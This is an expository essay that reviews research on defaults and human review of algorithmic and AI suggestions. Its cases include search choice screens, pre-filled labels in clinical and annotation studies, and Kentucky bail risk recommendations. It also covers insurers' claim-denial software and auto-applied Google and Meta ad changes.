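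Real choice screens have had mixed results. In *Competition and defaults in online search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo estimate that changes to default settings reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the difference to the design of the remedies, the number of users affected and local market conditions. In Europe, Google showed its choice screen only on new Android devices.

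DuckDuckGo's *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* was more optimistic. After testing its own menu on people's phones, the company predicted that Google's mobile share would immediately fall by 20% in the US, 22% in the UK and 16% in Australia if every smartphone user saw such a menu. DuckDuckGo would benefit from that change.

*Competition by Design*, a September 2025 paper by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that should help explain such differences, but reports no results. The experiment has 15 conditions, six on computers and nine on iPhones. Some iPhone users run a script that makes DuckDuckGo their default. Others choose from a menu of five search engines, the same menu with Google last, or a menu without Google. Participants rate the search engines at the start and again when the researchers check whether the changes have lasted. Inattention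 is the likelier reason if people stay with a new engine but still rate Google higher, whereas experience probably matters more if their ratings change too.

Kandula and colleagues also describe the remedies that a US court ordered in September 2025. Google may still pay for default positions, but only under one-year deals, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors. According to Allcott and colleagues, sharing data would barely change Google's market share, because Bing would improve only slightly and most Google users would never see the improvement. This conclusion depends on stronger assumptions than the rest of their analysis. The case was still on appeal in August 2026, when DuckDuckGo (2026) filed a brief about how Google's defaults distort users' choices.

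A choice screen makes switching easy and gives people who had never considered the matter a chance to decide, but it doesn't tell them what the alternatives are like. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority belongs to whoever has the information, and a person choosing between a familiar product and an unknown one still has very little information. The product is familiar because of the earlier default, so whoever controlled that default still influences the choice.

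The same problem could arise with AI assistants. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect companies to compete over defaults for chatbots as they have for search engines. If someone has only ever used the assistant that came with their phone, a menu of five others may do little to change what they use. Trying another assistant before being required to choose would give them more to base the decision on.

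## How well people check suggestions that AI has filled in

An AI assistant may fill in dozens of answers a day for one user, and each stands unless the user changes it. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people will check less as the answers get better. How much authority passes to the provider then depends partly on how many bad answers people still catch.

Reviewers can err by keeping a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a correct one. A design that makes one mistake rarer can make the other more common, so evaluating it requires counting both. Many studies test reliance on AI advice rather than pre-filling.

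### What filling in adds to the advice

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) comes close to the three-group design described earlier, which separates the effect of a suggestion from the effect of pre-filling it. The researchers hired online workers to label 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. The workers had 20 labels to choose from, including one for vaccine hesitancy, and five people labelled each excerpt. One group of workers had no help. Two groups read a list of labels suggested by the AI model GPT-4, but only one of them was told that the list came from AI. A fourth group saw the same labels already highlighted in the answer form.

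The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to agree on a label | No suggestions | With suggestions, depending on the format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Most of the change came from seeing the suggestions at all. Majority agreement rose by at least 41 percentage points, while the three formats differed by at most 6 points. Unanimous agreement depended more on the format and was highest, at 38%, when the labels were highlighted.

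These labels are matters of judgement, so workers who agreed with GPT-4 weren't necessarily wrong. But their agreement would mislead anyone who used the reviewed labels to grade the model. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had read its suggestions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent 66 seconds on each excerpt when labels were highlighted and 54 seconds without help, though the first group also had to rate the suggestions.

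*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* gives an earlier comparison, on a task with right and wrong answers. In the study, 18 clinicians, 14 of them still medical students, had to find medical terms in patients' notes and match each to a standard label. In the first stage, some got a list of ten possible labels whenever they highlighted a term. They usually searched further when the software was bad at labelling that kind of term. When the researchers removed a correct label that the software would normally have offered, clinicians searched less often. They labelled 53% of those terms correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups.

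In the second stage, everyone had the lists, but most clinicians also found many terms already marked and labelled. This nearly isolates the effect of pre-filling, although a mark also shows the user where to look. Clinicians accepted over 99% of the correct labels, and the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. Ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence" for a persistent cough, though the medical vocabulary defines that term as mental perseverance. Clinicians also kept a third of the marks on text that wasn't a medical term, such as "sister".

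Clinicians with pre-filled labels also found fewer of the terms that the software had missed, a median of 58% compared with 74% for those without. Only three clinicians worked without pre-filled labels in this stage, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But clinicians who had them also did worse than they had done in the first stage, by 12 points on average. Yet everyone who had worked with pre-filled labels said they made it easier to tag the remaining terms. An override rate would not capture these missed terms, because there was no suggestion to reject.

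### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what affects how carefully people check AI suggestions. They asked 2,784 Americans, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers, not an AI, had written the statements, so they controlled every error.

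Each participant saw ten tables. The figures for the first three were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, where four figures were wrong and three were right. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the correct one. Half of all participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. These three variations gave eight conditions.

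People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. Neither group did especially well, since someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%.

Having to type a correct number makes rejecting the AI's figure slightly more work, and Beck and colleagues present the effect of this mainly as a harm. But it may also have prevented some unnecessary rejections, because someone who has to look for the right number may discover that the AI's figure was correct. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. That would stop the work of correcting from influencing the judgement, but it might also bring back some of the unnecessary rejections.

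Even three errors in a row at the start did not make people measurably more suspicious, which is surprising given the earlier finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The bonus had no consistent effect either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected correct figures more often.

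The sceptics' advantage may depend on how many of the figures were wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong figures and 40% of correct ones, while a more trusting reviewer rejects 60% and 20%. If four of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 61% and the trusting reviewer's rises to 79%. The result is therefore a weak reason to prefer sceptics for checking a system that is usually right, unless a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

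Participants missed some kinds of error far more often than others. They missed about 18% of misspelt or invented numbers and 23% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but 69% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions to spot. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but confirming it took specialist knowledge, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these reviewers had much less real authority over mistakes they didn't know enough to recognise than over those they could see by comparing two numbers.

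The experiment doesn't measure the effect of pre-filling, because nobody did the task without a suggested figure. Participants also had to click whether they accepted or rejected a figure. But the correction requirement does show what happens when rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it.

### Planted errors in medical advice

Doctors miss errors too, even though they know far more about their subject than online workers know about emissions accounting. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

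For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy in those cases by about 29 percentage points. This is evidence of reliance on advice rather than of a default effect, because the recommendations were optional and doctors wrote their own answers.

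The losses were larger in an older mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each scan looked and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

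| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The least experienced radiologists accepted at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the most experienced accepted at most 54%. The true shares may be lower, because some radiologists could have rejected the suggestion and made a different mistake. The table also doesn't show how accurate they would have been without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in another simulated study, wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

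Studies that plant errors in AI suggestions can measure how people respond to a mistake, but not how often they will meet one. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model whose mistakes were all its own. The AI's help made them less accurate in 32 observations (0.6%) and more accurate in a larger number. Using a strict definition, the researchers attributed only 12 of the 32 losses to pathologists adopting an AI error.

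The two kinds of result are compatible. If 30% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers miss 80% of the errors, 24% of outcomes are wrong because of the AI. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers still miss 80% of the errors, the figure is 0.8%. A low rate of harm can therefore reflect accurate suggestions more than careful checking.

### Drafted replies and notes

AI drafts of patient messages and medical notes are closer to true pre-filling, since the text is ready before the clinician writes anything. Hospital records suggest that clinicians often don't use these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for almost a year and found that they used 19.4% of the drafted replies. Better instructions to the AI raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure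 messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real-world pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Examples showed that they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. This counts against the idea that people simply keep whatever AI puts in front of them. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that research at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing the drafts might offset it. An edited reply can still contain a mistake that nobody noticed, and none of these figures shows how many errors reached patients.

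There is better evidence that review catches errors in notes. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the clinician has to remember something that isn't on the page. The clinicians who overlooked unmarked medical terms in the labelling experiment had a similar problem.

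Doctors also seem to vary widely in how much they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI to write up consultations, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all the errors they found, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. These figures leave out any errors the GPs didn't notice. Doctors might check even less if their employers pressed them to accept the software's output.

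### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

Leaving a question blank is sometimes the best response. The five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be a good way to save effort.

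In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average rating was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time when no money was at stake, compared with 27.5% for people without it. If they had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer, they would have been right at least as often as people without it, so some must have given up correct answers, or never worked them out, because the AI offered a wrong one.

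In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. With these payments, participants who had AI advice gave more correct answers, but still fewer than people without AI. The payments may have worked better than the bonus in the emissions experiment because every answer earned or lost money, whereas only the top 10% of emissions reviewers could win the bonus.

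A pre-filled answer could make people even less willing to say "I don't know", since they would have to delete it first. The experiments didn't test this, because participants typed their answers into an empty field.

### Showing advice only on request

One proposed remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the user asks for it. *Think Before You Accept* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that people adopted AI suggestions more critically if they had to request or wait for them. The researchers called such measures cognitive forcing functions.

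The results for the film questions were less encouraging. Participants in one experiment saw the advice only if they asked for it, while those in the next saw it automatically.

| Group | Declined to answer, unpaid / paid | Answered correctly, unpaid / paid |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, first experiment | 32% / 41% | 28% / 27% |
| Advice on request | 2% / 8% | 11% / 16% |
| No AI, second experiment | 35% / 39% | 27% / 27% |
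| Automatic advice | 1% / 7% | 7% / 14% |

People did slightly better when they had to ask for advice, but the two rows come from separate experiments, so the difference may have other causes. Requiring people to ask had little chance to help, because they usually asked. On average, unpaid participants asked on 5.3 of the six questions, and those with money at stake asked on 4.5. Asking took one click, and participants had no warning that the advice was bad.

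A request button may be more helpful to people who already have an answer in mind and would rather not be interrupted. But when the AI is good, people who don't ask will miss correct advice. The film experiments can't measure this drawback, since the advice was almost always wrong.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The study examined whether the AI's advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold.

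The advice moved experts across the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. It corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. So even though the experts had written down an answer first, the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

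The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted must be higher. The study also had no group that saw the AI's estimate from the start, so it can't show how much answering first helped. The design does record what the expert thought before seeing the AI's answer, so a hospital could use it to count how often advice changed a decision and in which direction. However, experts must do the whole task themselves, which takes up much of the time that pre-filling is supposed to save.

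### Asking for a reason

The strongest evidence for any of these remedies comes from *Think Before You Accept*. Students at a US university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws: a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

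| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Students who accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject each one | 65% | 81% | 31% |
| Accept or reject each one and write a reason | 41% | 86% | 16% |

Requiring a reason cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. It didn't make students reject more of the sound ones, and the small rise in the second-to-last column could be due to chance. This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered acceptance of sound suggestions too.

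Having people decide on each suggestion separately did little on its own to reduce the share who accepted them all. In a third group, which could accept all eight suggestions with one choice, 32% did so, compared with the 31% who accepted all eight one at a time. Approval prompts for coding agents, which often require a click before each action, may therefore encourage less thought than they appear to.

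None of the suggestions was a default, because students had to choose whether to accept them. The experiment isolates the effect of asking for a reason but doesn't show why asking works. It may work because writing a reason takes time, or because the request hints that some suggestions are bad.

Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Among those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might have accepted a made-up theory that supported it. The researchers warn that the requirement may mainly help students who already know the subject.

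Requiring reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. That adds 37 minutes per 100 suggestions. If half are flawed, as in the experiment, the requirement keeps out about 12 bad suggestions, and each takes three extra minutes. If only 5% are flawed and students are just as good at spotting them, it keeps out about one, and each takes an extra half hour.

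Asking for reasons only when the AI is unsure would take less work. In the medical labelling experiment, the software classed about a third of its pre-filled labels as low-confidence, and 30% of those were wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. Requiring reasons only for the low-confidence labels would have covered about 60% of the errors for a third of the work. The software showed some clinicians a warning flag on these labels, but the flag didn't require them to do anything, and it made no noticeable difference to how often they corrected the labels.

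## Whether judges, doctors and officials overrule what software recommends

The students and online workers in studies of AI suggestions lose little if they miss an error. Judges, doctors and police officers have training, formal authority and a duty to decide for themselves. If the right to override a recommendation is enough to keep the decision with a person, it should be enough for these professionals.

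### Kentucky's bail reform

Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. In 2011, court officers interviewed each arrested person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. Defendants who couldn't pay stayed in jail until trial.

The score came from a checklist of 12 questions, not modern AI. It predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Judges heard only whether the total counted as low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high risk (14–24).

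A law that took effect in June 2011 added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated the risk score. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

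Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who had similar scores but different recommendations. After the reform, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above. Part of this gap arose because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because the groups had somewhat different criminal records. These differences also existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for about 6.2 percentage points.

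The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the result. Albright estimated that judges had already done so in about 80% of cases, and adjusted the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 were released without money bail, so the adjusted effect is an increase of 30–40%. The estimate relies on less than three months of pre-reform data.

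The result also held where judges learned almost nothing new from the risk level. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points, release without money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found much less impressive results from the same reform. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial, including those who paid bail, rose only from 63% to 67%.

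Release without money bail rose by 13 points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

### How judges can reject most recommendations and still be influenced

The two findings are compatible because an override rate doesn't measure a default effect. Just below Albright's cut-off, judges released about 29% of defendants without money bail after the reform, so they overruled about 71% of the recommendations. Without the recommendation, they would have released about 23% this way. If the recommendation never led a judge to require money bail instead, then out of every 100 recommendations, judges rejected 71, followed 23 that matched what they would have done anyway, and changed their decision in about six.

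The override rate also depends on where the legislature set the cut-off. About 90% of cases qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants that way. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the existing rate. Judges would then probably have overruled far fewer recommendations, even if the recommendations had no influence on them. The risk scores don't determine where the cut-off should be, so setting it was a policy decision.

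The studies also measured different outcomes. Albright looked at the first bail decision, and only until June 2013. Dropping money bail for someone who would have paid it changes that decision but not whether the person goes free, so Stevenson and Doleac's figures for release from jail show a smaller effect.

Other places have had mixed results. Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2002 to identify the least risky quarter of non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them an alternative to prison or jail. The median judge did so for only about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended, and the overall rate fell from 34% to 33%. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent".

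New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors supported reform, whereas Kentucky's judges are elected. But the reform changed many things at once, so it's hard to say how much the scores contributed.

Immigration officers may be easier to influence than judges. Albright cites a 2024 study by David Hausman, who found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not have caused the whole drop.

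### Who gets the blame

Kentucky's judges could overrule the recommendation in a few words, so effort probably doesn't explain its influence. Albright attributes it to liability. The mistake is public when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release partly protects the judge, because some of the blame for a lenient choice may then go to the legislature, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*.

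Judges already knew the risk level in most cases, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Its effect on their decisions is therefore good evidence that they were responding to something besides information. The study can't show that this was fear of blame, since some judges may have been following the intent of a new law.

Elections provide a more direct test. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Disagreeing with the software presumably took no more effort before an election than at other times, so public scrutiny is the likelier cause. The extra agreement made little difference to how many defendants missed court or were arrested again.

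McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a general model in which the recommendation serves as a reference point. They assume that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation. The decision-maker could face an audit or a malpractice claim or, if loss-averse, feel the loss more strongly.

Suppose that jailing a defendant who would have behaved well costs *J*, and releasing one who goes on to commit a crime costs *R*. If *p* is the probability of a crime, a judge who wants to minimise these costs should release the defendant when:

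*p* ≤ *J* / (*J* + *R*)

Now suppose the software recommends jail, and a judge who wrongly releases the defendant anyway suffers an extra personal cost, *D*. The judge will release the defendant only when:

*p* ≤ *J* / (*J* + *R* + *D*)

The judge has already taken account of the recommendation in estimating *p*, so *D* represents pressure and not information.

With invented values of 40 for *J*, 60 for *R* and 100 for *D*, the threshold falls from 40% to 20%. If the judge gives a defendant a 30% chance of committing a crime, release has an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 and jail has an expected loss of 0.7 × 40 = 28, so release is better. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.3 × (60 + 100) = 48, so the judge jails the defendant out of fear, despite knowing enough to make the right decision. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, this pressure makes decisions worse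 than if the software had recommended nothing.

Kentucky's recommendation had the opposite effect because it made a mistaken release less damaging to the judge. If the damage fell from 60 to 30, the judge's threshold for jailing a defendant would rise from 40% to 57%. This could be an improvement, because judges who worry only about visible mistakes will jail too many defendants. Some protection from blame may bring their decisions closer to what the public would want.

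### When software should say nothing

McLaughlin and Spiess advise designers that if people are afraid to reject a particular recommendation, the software should generally make it less often. They also advise that the software withhold its recommendation, or its risk score, when its estimate of what the person should do is least certain.

One of their examples shows why. The software has one number between 0 and 1, the judge has another, and the defendant's risk is the average of the two. Wrongly releasing and wrongly jailing a defendant each count as a loss of 1, so the judge should release the defendant if the numbers add up to 1 or less. The judge treats any software number above 0.5 as a recommendation to jail. Suppose a mistaken release against such a recommendation adds 0.5 to the judge's loss. The table shows the highest value of the judge's number at which the judge releases the defendant.

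| Software's number | Best threshold | Judge sees the score | Software withholds the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the judge does better without the score because the pressure does more harm than the missing information. In the last row, the score is informative enough to be worth showing, even though it makes the judge too cautious. With these numbers, the software should withhold the score when it estimates the risk at between about 43% and 57%.

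To apply this advice, a designer would need to know how much pressure people are under, which is hard to measure. The example also assumes that judges take a missing score to mean a medium risk. If they came to see it as a warning, withholding the score would create a new recommendation.

### Preset prescriptions

Doctors face a simpler default when they prescribe. Many electronic health records fill in the number of tablets, often with the same number for every patient, and the doctor can change it in seconds.

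Montoy and colleagues (2020, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) randomly varied the preset quantity for opioid painkillers in two US emergency departments, using 5, 10 or 15 tablets or a blank field. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the preset added 0.19 tablets to what doctors prescribed, so raising the preset from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets. In a trial that randomised whole clinics and emergency departments, Bachhuber and colleagues (2021) found that a preset of 10 tablets reduced new opioid prescriptions by about two tablets on average.

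A larger change had a larger effect in a study of surgical patients (Chiu et al., 2018, *JAMA Surgery*). When a US health system lowered its preset opioid prescription from 30 tablets to 12, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 rose from 2% to 25%, and the median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20. Many of the doctors who rejected the new preset seem to have used it as a starting point. The study compared periods before and after the change, so growing concern about opioids may explain some of the drop.

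The doctors in these studies kept most of the authority over the quantity, but the hospital could still change the average without persuading anyone about a particular patient.

### Institutions that make it hard to disagree

Some institutions make agreeing with software much quicker than disagreeing, or pressure staff to follow it. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described software that the US health insurer Cigna used to flag claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

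Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures are very weak evidence that the doctors agreed with the software. They appear to have signed mainly because it took less effort than disagreeing, which would have required opening the file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment.

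STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, pressed staff to follow an algorithm's estimates. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long older patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate and later tightened the target to 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool is only a guide and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan.

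Patients' lawyers alleged in a lawsuit that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often the original decisions were wrong. But a company can't assume that patients who don't appeal agree with the decision, especially when they are old and ill.

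Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software produces a risk level that helps determine how much protection the victim gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it's too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accepted the software's score about 95% of the time. It also cited a judicial review of the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk.

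Spain's interior ministry presents the score as support for officers, who are trained to overrule it when the evidence warrants. The 95% figure doesn't explain why they rarely do. They may be short of time, they may fear blame if they overrule the score and are wrong, or they may think the score is right. The 55 deaths also don't show whether officers should have disagreed more often. Most women in the system have a low score, so some killings would occur in that group even if the scores were as accurate as possible. To judge whether officers should have overruled the score, an investigator would need to know what they could have seen at the time.

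The remedy depends on the cause. If staff follow the software because overriding it takes more effort, an insurer could make it as quick to approve a claim as to reject it. If they fear liability, a hospital or police force could promise to protect staff who recorded a sensible reason for disagreeing. Neither measure would do much for an employee with a 1% target, who needs the target removed. Institutions could look for the cause by checking their own records to see whether overrides became rarer after a scandal or after managers tightened a target.

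### Whether people are right to disagree

If a low override rate means that the software is usually right, more overrides could make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city. The 62 judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including about 12% of those to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one.

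It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because a defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the economists could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to help estimate what similar defendants detained by strict judges would have done. For each judge, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Keeping the share the same let them compare whom the judge and the algorithm chose to release, regardless of how strict the judge was.

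About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Most defendants and the public would have been better served if these judges had overridden the algorithm less often.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime.

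The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the good judges by their override rates alone.

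## Edits and actions that AI carries out unless someone stops them

Kentucky's bail recommendations had no effect until a judge acted on them, but some AI tools act without waiting for approval. An AI assistant that tidies a company's customer database, for example, could list proposed changes for the user to make, ask for approval before making each one, or make them all and let the user undo any mistakes. The changes might be identical in all three designs, but only the third makes them if the user does nothing.

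Say the assistant finds 100 changes to make, 10 of which are mistakes. The user has time to check only half of them but spots all five mistakes in that half. If the user approves only what they have checked, the company gets 45 good changes and no bad ones. If the assistant acts unless stopped, the company gets 90 good changes and five mistakes. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a mistake does.

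Asking for approval gives this protection only if the user checks each request before approving it. Someone who approves requests without looking has to click much more and still ends up with the same 90 good changes and five mistakes.

### Automatic changes to advertising campaigns

Google Ads, which companies use to buy advertising from Google, has used several of these designs. It used to apply its own ad suggestions after 14 days unless the advertiser opted out, according to Practical Ecommerce. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Auto Applied Recommendations* says this caught some advertisers off guard. In April 2021, Google launched a broader, opt-in version on the grounds that reviewing recommendations takes time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Will Apply Recommendations Automatically If Opted In* (2021).

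Advertisers who turn on auto-apply can let Google add keywords, change bidding targets and improve the text of their ads, according to Google's *About applying recommendations automatically*. They choose which kinds of change to allow, and can see each change in a queue before Google applies it and in a history afterwards. Google says auto-apply never increases an advertiser's budget, though keywords and bids affect what the budget buys.

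A newer feature mixes the two approaches. AI Max uses AI to match ads to searches and customise their text, and advertisers can opt in to a test of it on half of a campaign's budget. Search Engine Land's *AI Max experiments arrive in Google Ads* reports that Google then applies the results automatically unless the advertiser turns this off. According to Google's *About AI Max experiments*, this setting is on the page where advertisers set up the test, so it is at least easy to find.

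Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automates more of the campaign. An advertiser using its Advantage+ tools supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and Meta's system selects who sees which version of the ad, where and at what price (Rijo, *Explaining Advantage+*, 2026). By 2025, Advantage+ was the default for sales, leads and app campaigns, and its "creative enhancements", which alter the ads themselves, were also on by default, according to PPC Land.

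Meta has also changed defaults that advertisers already relied on. In autumn 2025, it turned on its Dynamic Media feature for catalogue ads created through its developer interface, unless the advertiser opted out. Meta (2025) advised advertisers to add videos to their product catalogues only when they were ready to run in ads immediately. An advertiser who had been storing videos in the catalogue could now be publishing them.

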